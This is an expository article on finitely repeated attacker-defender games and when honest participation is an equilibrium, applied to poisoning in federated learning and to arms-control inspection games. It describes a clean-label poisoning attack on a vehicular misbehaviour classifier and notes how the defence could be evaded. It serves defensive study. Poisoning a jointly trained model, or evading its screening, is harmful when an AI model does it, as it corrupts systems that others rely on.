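# Finitely repeated attacker-defender games and when honest participation is a stable outcome

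## How a repeated game between attackers and a defended system is set up

A finitely repeated attacker-defender game models a contest over a system that lasts for a known number of rounds. In each round, an attacker decides whether to attack and a defender decides whether to protect the system, and both remember what happened in earlier rounds. Security researchers use these games to study airport patrols, computer networks and machine-learning systems that many parties train together. In such training, the attacker is often an ordinary participant with a chance to cheat, which raises the question of when honesty is in everybody's interest, in some rounds or in all of them. Here a participant is honest, whatever its motives, if it follows the protocol, meaning that it does not attack or that it sends its true data or update.

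The stage game is the one-round game that the players repeat. It consists of the players, their available actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for a player after costs, and the theory assumes that players maximise its expected value. A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy picks the action at random, with chosen probabilities. Mixed strategies are often sensible in security because an attacker can easily avoid a patrol that keeps to a timetable.

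A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road and both keep right are in a Nash equilibrium, because either would crash by switching sides alone.

### Federated learning and poisoning

Much of the recent work on honest participation concerns federated learning, in which participants train a model together without sharing their data. In a training round, as described in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), participants download the current model from a server, train it on their own data, and send back the changed parameters. The server combines these into a new shared model and sends it out again. Because the server has no access to the data, it cannot check that an update came from real training. The server usually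 combines updates by averaging them. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (Shome and Eiers, 2026) points out that this method is fragile because it gives every update equal weight, whoever sent it. A participant can move a plain average as far as it likes by sending a large enough false update.

Corrupting the training in this way is called poisoning. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes data poisoning, in which the attacker inserts or alters training examples, from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the model's parameters, for instance by sending a malicious update. Shome and Eiers consider model poisoning stronger because the update need not resemble one produced by ordinary training. In a clean-label attack, the attacker controls the examples but not their labels. NIST's example is malware detection,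 where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but the label comes from an outside process such as matching antivirus signatures.

Most defences against poisoning assume Byzantine participants, who may do anything, however much it harms their own interests. A game-theoretic model instead assumes that an attacker attacks only if it benefits from doing so.

### A two-by-two game of attack and defence

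*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues, 2026) bases a repeated game on a simulated attack. Vehicles in a network broadcast safety messages about their position, speed and acceleration, and jointly train a classifier to tell genuine messages from falsified ones. Each vehicle averages its model with those of neighbouring vehicles, without a central server.

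The attack alters 10 percent of the genuine messages in the training data of compromised vehicles. It replaces their most informative features with values above the 99th percentile that are typical of falsified messages, but keeps the label "benign". The classifier learns to accept those values, so it mistakes falsified messages that carry them for genuine ones. The defence runs once at each vehicle before the joint training. It gives every benign-labelled message a suspicion score, relabels the most suspicious ones as malicious and discards some of the others. The score combines five signs, including closeness to the falsified messages, the labels of the 11 nearest neighbours, and the presence of near-identical copies.

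Sagduyu and colleagues tested both the attack and the defence on the VeReMi extension dataset, a public collection of vehicle messages for research on misbehaviour. Without the defence, the attack succeeded much more often as the number of compromised vehicles grew, but accuracy on unaltered messages hardly changed, so a defender who monitored only that accuracy would not have noticed the attack. With the defence, attack success stayed low and accuracy on unaltered messages did not fall. This second result is weaker than it looks, because the defence searches for repeated values and this attack writes the same values into message after message, which an attacker who knew about the defence could avoid doing.

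The game is described by two success probabilities and two costs. An attack succeeds with probability r_A if the defender does nothing and with the lower probability r_D if it defends. Attacking costs c_A and defending costs c_D. The number of compromised vehicles is fixed, and each player chooses once, at the same time as the other. Each cell of the table lists the defender's payoff first. The numbers in brackets are for an example with r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.1.

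| | Attack | Do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defend | −r_D − c_D, r_D − c_A (−0.3, −0.3) | −c_D, 0 (−0.1, 0) |
| Do not defend | −r_A, r_A − c_A (−0.8, 0.3) | 0, 0 |

Defence lowers the attacker's chance of success by Δ = r_A − r_D, which is 0.6 here. The defender wants to defend against an attack if c_D is below Δ. The attacker wants to attack a defended system if c_A is below r_D, and an undefended one if c_A is below r_A. These comparisons determine every Nash equilibrium.

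| Equilibrium | Condition on the attacker's cost | Condition on the defender's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Defend, attack | c_A ≤ r_D | c_D ≤ Δ |
| Do not defend, attack | c_A ≤ r_A | c_D ≥ Δ |
| Do not defend, do not attack | c_A ≥ r_A | any |
| Defend, do not attack | c_A ≥ r_D | c_D = 0 only |
| Both players randomise | r_D < c_A < r_A | 0 < c_D < Δ |

In a single round, "defend, do not attack" is not stable if the defence cost c_D is positive, because a defender who expects no attack does better by not defending. The only honest outcome that can then be stable is "do not defend, do not attack", which requires c_A to be at least r_A so that attacking an undefended system brings no net gain. Complete honesty in a single round therefore depends on the attacker's costs, and a better detector does not widen the range of costs for which it holds.

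In the illustrative case, no pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium. If the system is open, the attacker earns 0.3 by attacking, so the defender prefers to defend and lose 0.3 instead of 0.8. If the system is defended, the attacker would lose 0.3 by attacking and so does not attack. The defender then saves 0.1 by dropping the defence, which makes attacking profitable again. John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, and here the only one is mixed. Each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between attacking and not attacking, or between defending and not defending, because otherwise the other would not randomise. The attacker therefore attacks with probability c_D/Δ = 0.1/0.6 = 1/6, and the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/Δ = 0.3/0.6 = 1/2. The attacker's expected payoff is 0, and the defender's is −(1/6)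 × 0.8, or about −0.133. The participant is honest five times out of six, but the probability of no attack in ten independent rounds is only about 16 percent.

Oddly, the formulas make the attack probability depend on the defender's cost and not the attacker's. Raising c_A from 0.5 to 0.7, perhaps through fines, leaves the attack probability at 1/6. The defender defends one time in six instead of one in two, but still loses 0.133. Fines don't help the defender until c_A reaches r_A, when attacks can stop altogether. Halving the cost of defence halves the attack probability.

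The defence proposed by Sagduyu and colleagues can make attacks less frequent, but it cannot enlarge the region where nobody attacks. The boundary of that region is c_A = r_A, and r_A is by definition the success rate without the defence. A better defence turns some certain attacks into occasional ones and makes the occasional ones rarer. Sagduyu and colleagues claim that their defence shifts the system towards "no-attack" equilibria, but when they measure how much of the range of possible costs favours attack, they divide the mixed region between "attack" and "no attack" according to the equilibrium probabilities. A lower attack rate therefore counts as more no-attack area. They also find that this area shrinks as the number of compromised vehicles grows. They take the success rates from simulation but treat the costs as free parameters, so the results do not establish which equilibrium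 real vehicles would face.

### From one round to many

In the repeated game, the players play the stage game for T rounds, where T is called the horizon. The game is finitely repeated when T is fixed and the players know it. A history is the record of what everyone did in all rounds so far. *Repeated Games* (Slantchev, 2004) defines a strategy as a rule that assigns an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, to every history that could arise. The vehicle game has four possible outcomes per round, so 262,144 histories can precede the tenth round, and a complete strategy has to cover all of them. Each player's payoffs are added up over the rounds, sometimes with a discount that makes later ones count for less.

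Players in this standard set-up see each other's past actions but not the probabilities behind them. An attacker who met a defence in round three cannot tell whether the defender always defends or chose at random. Even assuming that past actions are visible is optimistic for poisoning, since clean-label attacks are designed to escape the defender's notice.

After any history of play, the remaining rounds form a subgame. A Nash equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it remains an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. This requirement rules out empty threats. *Repeated Games* (Ozdaglar, 2010) gives an example in which player 1 earns 6 a round by cooperating and could get 7 by deviating. Player 2 can punish with an action that limits player 1 to 0, but player 2 then loses 100 in every round. If the game never ends and player 1 is patient, a threat to punish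 forever deters player 1 from deviating, and the two strategies are a Nash equilibrium. They are not subgame-perfect, because after a deviation player 2 would rather forgive than lose 100 a round. A company's threat to close its own service after the first attack lacks credibility for much the same reason.

A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as possible, so it limits how severely they can punish it. In the illustrative vehicle game, the defender's minmax payoff is −0.3, which it gets by defending against someone who always attacks. The attacker's is 0, because it can always stay out, and the defender can make attacks unprofitable by defending at least half the time. The attacker already gets 0 in the one-round equilibrium, so when the players repeat the game, future punishment cannot leave it worse off than that.

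An approximate equilibrium relaxes the Nash condition by allowing a player to gain up to a small amount, epsilon, from changing strategy alone. In the example, "defend, do not attack" is an approximate equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.1. The attacker would gain nothing by attacking, and the defender would save only the 0.1 cost of defence by not defending. Whether this outcome counts as stable therefore depends on whether the defender would change strategy to save 0.1.

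Under commitment, the defender moves first by binding itself to a rule, such as an audit rate, which the attacker learns before choosing. If the defender in the example commits to defending half the time, the attacker's expected gain from attacking is exactly 0. At a slightly higher rate, the attacker strictly prefers to stay out. The defender then loses about 0.05 a round instead of 0.133, even though it defends at most slightly more often than before. Without commitment, the defender is willing to defend only if the attacker attacks at least one time in six.

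Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) note in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* that, in any game, commitment never leaves the defender worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, provided that an indifferent attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. A defender can benefit from committing to an action that it would never choose otherwise. In their small example, one of the two actions available to the player who commits is always worse than the other, whatever the other player does, but committing to use it half the time raises the committing player's payoff from 1 to 2.5 because the other player responds differently. They also describe systems based on this logic, including one that scheduled checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles airport.

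*Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (2016) explains that defenders are usually credited with this power because an attacker can watch a defender for a long time before acting, which gives the defender a reputation for following a particular rule. This argument fails for attackers who do not or cannot watch. Korzhyk and colleagues mention undercover officers as one obstacle to surveillance.

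### What "stable" can mean

"Stable" does not always mean the same thing when applied to honest participation. The weakest sense is Nash equilibrium, in which no single player gains by deviating. Whether this condition holds depends on which deviations the model includes. In the vehicle game, for example, the attacker can attack or refrain but cannot redesign the attack. Subgame perfection also requires that the threats that sustain honest behaviour be credible.

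A stricter condition, called strong Nash equilibrium, also rules out gains by groups that deviate together. Such groups are a practical concern in federated learning because one attacker may control many participants at once, as Raj P V and colleagues describe. A proof that one vehicle cannot profit from poisoning does not show that forty vehicles controlled by the same attacker cannot. The game above avoids this problem by treating all compromised vehicles as a single player.

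Stability can also mean that players who adjust by trial and error return to the equilibrium after a disturbance. *No-regret learning and mixed Nash equilibria* (Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues, 2020) studies a large family of learning rules that shift probability towards the actions with the best record so far. It proves that an equilibrium can attract such learners from nearby only if it is strict, meaning that any player who changed strategy alone would do worse. *Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) extends the result to learners with noisy or partial information about payoffs. Some learning processes do reach mixed equilibria, which is the starting point of *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025). A mixed equilibrium is never strict, so the one in the example, with attacks one time in six, cannot attract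 the learners covered by the first two papers. "Do not defend, do not attack" is strict whenever defending costs something and c_A is above r_A.

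## What a known last round does to honesty

In a repeated game, a participant who would cheat in a one-round game may stay honest for a while if cheating now would reduce its later payoffs. But if everyone knows which round is the last, cheating in that round has no later consequences, and players who look ahead take this into account in earlier rounds. How much honesty remains depends on the equilibria of the stage game. Unless noted otherwise, payoffs below are not discounted.

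### Honesty that needs no threats

The easiest case is a stage game in which honesty is a Nash equilibrium. Suppose every player plays its part in that equilibrium in every round, whatever has happened before. Cheating cannot improve a player's current payoff, because honesty is an equilibrium of the stage game, and it cannot improve later payoffs, because the others do not react to it. This holds after every history, so the strategies are subgame-perfect for any horizon. They contain no punishments, so they would work even if players could not see what the others had done. In the vehicle game of Sagduyu and colleagues, this case arises when the cost of attacking, c_A, is at least r_A, the attack's chance of success against an undefended system.

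When players know which round is last, no threat or promise can influence them there, so their strategies in that round must form an equilibrium of the stage game. This is true of Nash equilibria as well as subgame-perfect ones, since a player who could do better in the last round would do so. An all-honest equilibrium, in which every participant is honest in every round reached, therefore exists exactly when the stage game has an equilibrium in which all participants are honest. If it has none, repetition can add honest rounds before the end but cannot make every round honest.

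### Backward induction

Now suppose that honesty is not a stage equilibrium, and that each player gets the same payoff in every stage equilibrium, usually because there is only one. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players must play a stage equilibrium in round T after any history. Each player's last-round payoff is therefore fixed, whatever happens in round T−1. So in round T−1 the players care only about that round's payoff, and they must play a stage equilibrium there too. The total payoff for the last two rounds is then also fixed, so the same argument applies to round T−2 and each earlier round, back to round 1.

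This argument is backward induction. Yang and Rinard (2023), in *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games*, cite the result as standard textbook material. The result holds even for a game with several equilibria, as long as each player's payoff is the same in all of them.

The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version in Sorin's *Repeated Games with Complete Information* (1992), two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat, while a lone cheater gets 4 and its victim gets 0. In a single round, a player gets more by cheating, whatever the other player does. If both players know the game will last exactly 100 rounds, backward induction leads them to cheat in every round, so each gets 100 in total instead of the 300 they would have got by cooperating throughout.

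### Threats between equilibria

If a player gets different payoffs in different stage equilibria, the others can threaten it with an equilibrium that pays it less. Yang and Rinard illustrate this with a small game with abstract actions. We can read it as a security game in which the row player is a participant who can cheat or be honest, and the column player is a server that can trust or check. The participant's payoff is listed first.

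| | Trust | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheat | 3, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Be honest | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

"Be honest, trust" is not an equilibrium, because the participant could get 3 by cheating. The two pure equilibria are "cheat, trust", where the participant gets 3, and "be honest, check", where it gets 1. The server gets 1 in every case, so it is willing to either trust or check.

Over two rounds, the following strategies are subgame-perfect. In round 1, the participant is honest and the server trusts it. If the participant was honest in round 1, it cheats in round 2 and the server trusts it. If it cheated in round 1, it is honest in round 2 and the server checks. Cheating in round 1 would gain the participant 1 but lose it 2 in round 2, so it stays honest and earns 5 in total instead of 4. The threat to check is credible because both round 2 outcomes are equilibria. In effect, though, the server rewards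 honesty in round 1 by letting the participant cheat in round 2. There is also an all-honest equilibrium, in which the server checks in both rounds, but the participant then earns only 2 in total.

In Yang and Rinard's other example, which has more rounds, two players can earn 3 each from a pair of actions that is not a stage equilibrium. The stage game has an equilibrium that gives each player 2 and others that give each player 1. The players use the non-equilibrium pair for the first T−2 of T rounds and the better equilibrium for the last two. If anyone deviates, they switch immediately to a pure equilibrium that gives each player 1 and stay there. Each player earns 3(T−2) + 4 = 3T − 2, which is 28 over ten rounds, compared with at most 20 from playing a stage equilibrium every round. A player who deviates just before the last two rounds loses 1 in each of them, so the threat deters any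 deviation that gains no more than 2.

If the profitable pair stands for honesty, this equilibrium is honest until two rounds from the end. More generally, the closing phase must be long enough that a cheater would lose at least as much during it as they gained by cheating once. If cheating gains 5 and the bad equilibrium gives the cheater 2 less per round than the good one, three closing rounds are enough. The number of closing rounds needed does not grow with T, so nearly every round of a long game can be honest.

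Yang and Rinard prove exactly when a two-player game allows a departure from stage-equilibrium play in some subgame-perfect equilibrium, for some horizon. It does so in either of two situations:

- Both players have more than one stage-equilibrium payoff, and at least one combination of strategies is not a stage equilibrium.
- Only one player has more than one stage-equilibrium payoff, and in some combination of strategies that player fails to make its best response while the other player makes its own.

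The extra requirement is needed because a player with only one equilibrium payoff has nothing to lose at the end. In the last round where play departs from equilibrium, such a player must already be doing what is best for it. The server in the two-round game is such a player. The condition covers any departure from equilibrium, so it must be checked separately whether the honest combination is one.

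Even when the condition holds, players may be able to depart from equilibrium only if the game has many rounds. Yang and Rinard construct a family of games with an adjustable bad payoff. If that payoff is −98, no departure is possible with fewer than 50 rounds, but one is possible with more than 101. Testing short games therefore cannot rule out threats in longer ones. If the payoff is 1, players restricted to pure strategies can never depart from equilibrium, but players who may randomise can do so with three or more rounds.

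For two players who may randomise, Yang and Rinard also give an algorithm that decides the question for any stage game. For more players, they give a sufficient condition and a necessary one, but some games satisfy only the necessary condition, and it is still unknown whether an algorithm can decide every case. This gap matters for federated learning, which usually has many participants.

### The finite-horizon folk theorems

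A folk theorem describes the range of outcomes that repetition can support. The name comes from the original result for infinitely repeated games, which game theorists knew before anyone published it. These theorems deal with average payoffs that are feasible, meaning the players can reach them by mixing outcomes of the stage game, and individually rational, meaning each player gets at least its minmax payoff.

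Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved a version of the folk theorem for subgame-perfect equilibria. For any feasible and individually rational payoffs, some subgame-perfect equilibrium gives payoffs as close to them as desired if the horizon is long enough. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, showed that each player needs at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the stage game, and that the players' interests must differ enough for the group to punish and reward them separately.

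In the proof, players near the end threaten to finish with a fixed number of rounds of the stage equilibrium that is worst for the offender. Earlier, they can hold an offender to its minmax payoff for a while and then reward those who carried out the punishment. The closing phase stays the same length as the horizon grows, so its effect on the average payoff shrinks.

Smith also found a weaker condition that is both necessary and sufficient. One player must have two different equilibrium payoffs, and the threat of the lower one must be able to force this player into actions that give another player two different payoffs, and so on until the chain includes everyone. In Smith's three-player example, one player's equilibrium payoff can vary from the start, another's only from 5 rounds on, and the last one's only from 19. If the chain stops early, every player outside it gets exactly their single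 stage-equilibrium payoff in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however long the game. In *A note on "Necessary and sufficient conditions for the perfect finite horizon folk theorem"*, Demeze-Jouatsa (2018) showed that the strategies in Smith's proof are not subgame-perfect, but proved the result another way.

Players with identical interests are harder to punish. In a three-player example that Yang and Rinard take from earlier work, two players always receive the same payoff. Each has a minmax payoff of 0, but no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives either of them less than 0.5 a round on average, because neither will help to punish the other. Participants controlled by a single attacker would have the same reason not to punish one another.

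The Nash version, from Benoit and Krishna's *Nash equilibria of finitely repeated games* (1987), places weaker conditions on the stage game. As Sorin presents it, the stage game needs only one equilibrium for each player that gives that player more than its minmax payoff. The players follow the desired path and finish with a series of these equilibria. If a player deviates before that final series, the others hold it to its minmax payoff until the end. Nash equilibrium does not require that the others would want to carry out this punishment.

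*Finitely Repeated Games*, by González-Díaz, gives an example in which Nash equilibria can have much higher average payoffs than subgame perfect equilibria. The stage game has a single equilibrium, with a payoff of 2 for each player, so subgame perfection allows only 2 per round. Nash equilibria of the repeated game can approach an average of 5 each by alternating between outcomes with payoffs (9, 1) and (1, 9).

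The weaker condition does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. Its equilibrium payoff of 1 is also each player's minmax payoff, so the players have no harsher punishment available. Sorin proves that if the stage game's only equilibrium payoffs are the minmax payoffs, every Nash equilibrium of the finitely repeated game yields those same payoffs.

### The vehicle game over ten rounds

The vehicle game with r_A = 0.8, r_D = 0.2, c_A = 0.5 and c_D = 0.1 has a single stage-game equilibrium, in which the attacker attacks with probability 1/6 and the defender defends with probability 1/2. By backward induction, the players use these probabilities in every round of every subgame-perfect equilibrium, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds. Ten rounds therefore pass without an attack about 16 percent of the time, and fifty rounds do so only about once in 9,000 times. The defender loses 1.33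 on average over ten rounds.

Nash equilibrium allows much more honesty. The defender's equilibrium payoff of −0.133 is better than its minmax payoff of −0.3, so the attacker can threaten it. Consider these strategies:

- In every round but the last, the defender defends and the attacker does not attack.
- In the last round, both play the mixed stage equilibrium.
- If the defender ever fails to defend before the last round, the attacker attacks in every remaining round.
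- If the attacker attacks, the defender carries on as before.

The attacker has no reason to deviate, because it loses 0.3 by attacking a defended system and gains nothing on average by attacking in the last round. The defender would gain 0.1 by relaxing in the second-to-last round, but it would then face a certain attack in the last round. Its best reply would be to defend and lose 0.3 instead of 0.133, so it would lose 0.167 to gain 0.1. Relaxing earlier is worse, because the defender also loses an extra 0.2 in each round in between. Neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, so these strategies form a Nash equilibrium for any horizon of two or more rounds.

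The attacker is now certain to be honest in nine of the ten rounds, and the probability of no attack rises from 16 to 83 percent. The defender loses 1.03 instead of 1.33. The defender benefits from being threatened because the threat forces it to keep up a defence it would otherwise drop.

However, the threat is not credible. Suppose the defender relaxes in round 1 and then, expecting nine attacks, defends in every remaining round. To carry out the threat, the attacker would attack a defended system nine times and lose 2.7 in total, when it could lose nothing by staying out. If the defender kept relaxing instead, the attacks would be profitable, but the defender would be making a mistake. Neither pattern is an equilibrium of the remaining game. A defender who understands this can relax without fearing the attacks, so the honest rounds unravel.

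A better defence weakens the threat further. If the attacker is certain to attack in the last round, the defender's payoff is r_D(1 − c_D/Δ) lower than in the stage equilibrium, where Δ = r_A − r_D. If r_D falls to 0.05, this penalty is only about 0.043, so three closing rounds are needed to outweigh the 0.1 the defender gains by relaxing. With a perfect defence, r_D is 0 and the penalty disappears. The stage-equilibrium payoffs then equal the minmax payoffs, so Sorin's result applies, and even in the Nash equilibria the attacker attacks with probability c_D/Δ in every round.

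The same reasoning extends to other costs. The table leaves out the boundary cases and assumes a positive c_D and a long enough horizon.

| Costs | Subgame-perfect equilibria | Nash equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| c_A above r_A | No attacks | No attacks |
| c_A between r_D and r_A, c_D below Δ | Attack with probability c_D/Δ in every round | Honest rounds possible before the end, if r_D is above 0 |
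| c_A below r_D, c_D below Δ | Attack in every round | Attack in every round |
| c_A below r_A, c_D above Δ | Attack in every round | Honest rounds possible before the end, under a threat to defend at a loss |

### What each concept is worth as a prediction

Nash equilibrium is a weak forecast because it allows too many outcomes. The threat that keeps the defender vigilant can also keep it passive. In a four-round version of the example, the attacker can attack an undefended system in round 1 and earn 0.3, while threatening to attack in every later round if the defender resists. Defending in round 1 would raise the defender's payoff by 0.5, but three further rounds of certain attack would lower it by 3 × 0.167 = 0.5, so the defender gains nothing by resisting. Both this extortion and the honest pattern are Nash equilibria.

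It also makes many other equilibria possible. Sorin notes that the Nash folk theorem holds if each player can earn more than its minmax payoff in some Nash equilibrium of some finite repetition, and if some feasible outcome gives every player more than its minmax payoff. The vehicle game meets these conditions because extortion gives the attacker a positive payoff. In a long game, Nash equilibria therefore range from almost complete honesty to undefended attacks in more than a third of the rounds, so finding an honest equilibrium is weak evidence that honesty will occur.

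Still, an empty threat can last if nobody tests it. A defender that never relaxes never learns what the attacker would do, and it may not know the attacker's costs well enough to predict it. This uncertainty can make a threat effective, but analyzing it requires a reputation model that specifies where the uncertainty comes from. In the example with known payoffs, the attacker earns 0 whether or not the defender believes the threat, so it has no reason to encourage that belief.

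Nash equilibrium is more useful for negative results. If no Nash equilibrium contains an honest round, then no subgame-perfect equilibrium does either, and no scheme of threats within the game can produce one. Subgame perfection is the better standard for a claim that honesty is stable. In the vehicle game, it also predicts an attack rate of 1/6 regardless of history. That prediction relies on the players reasoning back from the last round and expecting each other to do the same, even after a move that the theory rules out.

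Subgame-perfect threats can also fail if the players can talk. In Yang and Rinard's T-round example, a deviation leads to an equilibrium that gives each player 1, although another equilibrium gives each 2, so both would gain by forgiving the deviation. If they expect to forgive, the last round gives each player 2 after any history, the threat disappears, and backward induction applies again. Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, studied equilibria that survive such renegotiation. They found that as the horizon grows, the set of payoffs shrinks either to a single point or to a connected set of efficient outcomes, in which no player can gain without another losing. The two-round trust game is less exposed to this problem because the server gets 1 whether or not it punishes, so it gains nothing by forgiving.

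A known last round does not by itself determine whether players cooperate. *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (Benoît and Krishna, 1998) describes an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the weight players give the next round, relative to the current one, falls towards one half. Mutual cooperation pays 2 and mutual cheating pays 0, so at a ratio of one half, cooperating forever is worth 2 + 1 + 1/2 + ..., or 4. If a lone cheater gets 5, cooperation never starts, even though the game has no last round. If the cheater gets 4, a folk theorem holds when the players are patient enough early on. The paper therefore treats any repeated game as ordinary rounds followed by an "end-game", which may be a different kind of game. Players can cooperate in the ordinary rounds if the end-game has several equilibria whose payoffs differ enough to threaten every player with a serious loss.

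## Inspections, deposits and defenders who commit in advance

A defender can make its threats credible by committing to its inspections in advance, or by holding a deposit that a participant loses for cheating. Both methods can work even in the last round.

### Inspections that can run out

The earliest inspection games dealt with arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) models an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line under a limit on military production, or seismic events under a nuclear test ban. The usual version has n periods and m < n inspections. In each period the inspector decides whether to inspect, and the other player, the inspectee, decides whether to comply or commit a violation. The inspectee can count the inspections, so it always knows how many remain. The inspector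 discovers a violation only by inspecting in the same period, which ends the game.

Dresher solved two cases, one in which the inspectee wants to violate once and one in which it violates as often as it can. The general solution comes from von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, where the inspectee intends up to k violations. A successful violation gains the inspectee a reward r and costs the inspector the same amount. If the inspector catches the violation, the inspectee pays a penalty of b times r, which the inspector gains. After each period the players face a smaller game of the same kind, so the value of the whole game to the inspector, v(n, m, k), follows from the values of smaller ones:

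| Inspector's payoff | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | v(n−1, m−1, k) | b·r, and the game ends |
| Do not inspect | v(n−1, m, k) | v(n−1, m, k−1) − r |

If there are at least as many inspections as periods, the inspectee acts legally throughout and the value is 0. If no inspections remain, it violates in every period until it has used up its k violations or the game ends. In between, both players randomise. For rewards of 1, the solution uses two sums, in which C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of n:

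- s(n, m) = C(n, 0)·b^m + C(n, 1)·b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)
- t(n, m, k) = C(n−1, m) + C(n−2, m) + … + C(n−k, m)

The value is v(n, m, k) = −t(n, m, k)/s(n, m), and the inspector inspects in the current period with probability s(n−1, m−1)/s(n, m).

The inspection probability does not depend on k, the number of intended violations. The table assumes that the inspector later learns what happened in periods without an inspection, which is rarely true. Since the inspector would act the same way without this information, the solution also holds when it never learns this. Von Stengel proves that this works only if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake.

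In a game with three periods, one inspection, one intended violation, and a reward and penalty of 1, we have s(3, 1) = 1 + 3 = 4 and t(3, 1, 1) = C(2, 1) = 2, so the value to the inspector is −1/2. The inspector inspects in the first period with probability s(2, 0)/s(3, 1) = 1/4. If it did not inspect in the first period, it inspects in the second with probability s(1, 0)/s(2, 1) = 1/3, and otherwise in the third.

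The recursion gives the same answer. These are the inspector's payoffs while it still has its inspection:

| | Two periods left: legal | Two periods left: violate | Three periods left: legal | Three periods left: violate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Do not inspect | 0 | −1 | −1/3 | −1 |

If the inspector inspects while the inspectee acts legally, the inspector's payoff is −1, because the violation will then come later and succeed. Suppose the inspector inspects with probability p when two periods are left. Its expected payoff is −p if the inspectee acts legally and 2p − 1 if the inspectee violates. These are equal at p = 1/3, where both are −1/3. With three periods left, −1/3 is therefore the inspector's payoff if it does not inspect and the inspectee acts legally. Its expected payoff is then −1/3 − 2p/3 if the inspectee acts legally and 2p − 1 if the inspectee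 violates. These are equal at p = 1/4, where both are −1/2.

The inspectee also randomises, violating with probability 1/4 in the first period and 1/3 in the second if the inspection is still unused. Over the whole game, it stays honest with probability 1/4, the inspector catches it with probability 1/8, and it violates undetected with probability 5/8.

Empty threats made many outcomes possible in the vehicle game, but they cannot change the equilibrium payoffs here. Von Stengel shows that every Nash equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as the subgame-perfect one, even if their interests are not strictly opposed. This is because, as in Sorin's theorem, both players already get their minmax payoffs.

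### Announcing the schedule

Maschler (1966) pointed out in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game* that the inspectee can't openly threaten to break its word, because it has promised to do its duty. The inspector, however, is free to announce in advance how it will randomise, a form of commitment called inspector leadership. It might use a roulette wheel, for instance, so that the inspectee can verify the probabilities but cannot predict the result.

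Leadership helps when the inspector prefers no violation to a caught one, since any violation means its inspections have failed to deter. Suppose the inspector's payoff is now −0.5 for catching a violation and still −1 for a successful violation, and the inspectee's payoffs are unchanged. Without an announcement, the inspector uses the same probabilities as before, 1/4 and then 1/3. The inspectee violates with probability 0.4 in the first period and 2/3 in the second, if the inspection is still unused. The inspector's expected payoff is −0.8, and the inspectee stays honest throughout only 10 percent of the time.

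If the inspector announces the same schedule in advance, the inspectee gets the same expected payoff from violating as from acting legally. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium of this leadership game, however, it acts legally as long as the inspection remains available. If it did anything else, the inspector could announce a slightly higher probability of inspection and make legal action strictly better. The inspector's payoff rises to −0.5, and the inspectee acts legally throughout the game with probability one half.

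The other half of the time, the inspector uses its inspection in the first or second period, and the inspectee then violates safely, since an announcement about future inspections cannot deter it when none are left. The inspectee was honest earlier because it was waiting for this to happen. To the inspectee, the chance that the inspection will be used before the last period is worth exactly as much as violating at once.

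A heavier penalty makes this less likely. With b = 10, the inspector saves its inspection for the last period with probability 11/13, so the inspectee stays honest throughout about 85 percent of the time. Without commitment, the heavier penalty would leave the inspectee's violation probabilities at 0.4 and 2/3, just as fines left the attack rate unchanged in the vehicle game. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) reports that the political scientist George Tsebelis made the same point about criminal law. This point holds only if the authorities cannot commit.

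Von Stengel suggests that a treaty could also replace the fixed number of inspections with an overall frequency, using a public randomising device. If the inspector in the example inspects each period with probability 1/2, whatever has happened before, a violation never has a positive expected payoff, so the inspectee has no reason to violate, even in the last period. This takes 1.5 inspections on average instead of 1.

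### The deposit rule

Many computer systems work in this second way, with audits that can come in any round. Suppose a participant can take part for T rounds and gets a payment w in each. Cheating in a round brings it an extra gain g, which it keeps even if caught. The defender detects cheating with probability d and then expels the participant from all later rounds. Let V_t be the most that the participant can expect to earn from round t onwards if it has not been expelled. Cheating in round t gains it g but loses it V_(t+1) with probability d, so it cheats if g is greater than d × V_(t+1).

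Only the participant makes choices here, because the defender has committed to its audit rate and to expulsion. Honesty is subgame-perfect if no plan of cheating, in any combination of rounds, would earn the participant more from any point on. For T = 10, g = 2.8, d = 0.5 and w = 1, working backwards gives:

| Round t | Expected loss from cheating, d × V_(t+1) | Best choice | V_t |
|---|---|---|---|
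| 10 | 0 | Cheat | 1 + 2.8 = 3.8 |
| 9 | 1.9 | Cheat | 1 + 2.8 + 0.5 × 3.8 = 5.7 |
| 8 | 2.85 | Be honest | 1 + 5.7 = 6.7 |
| 7 | 3.35 | Be honest | 7.7 |
| 1 | 6.35 | Be honest | 13.7 |

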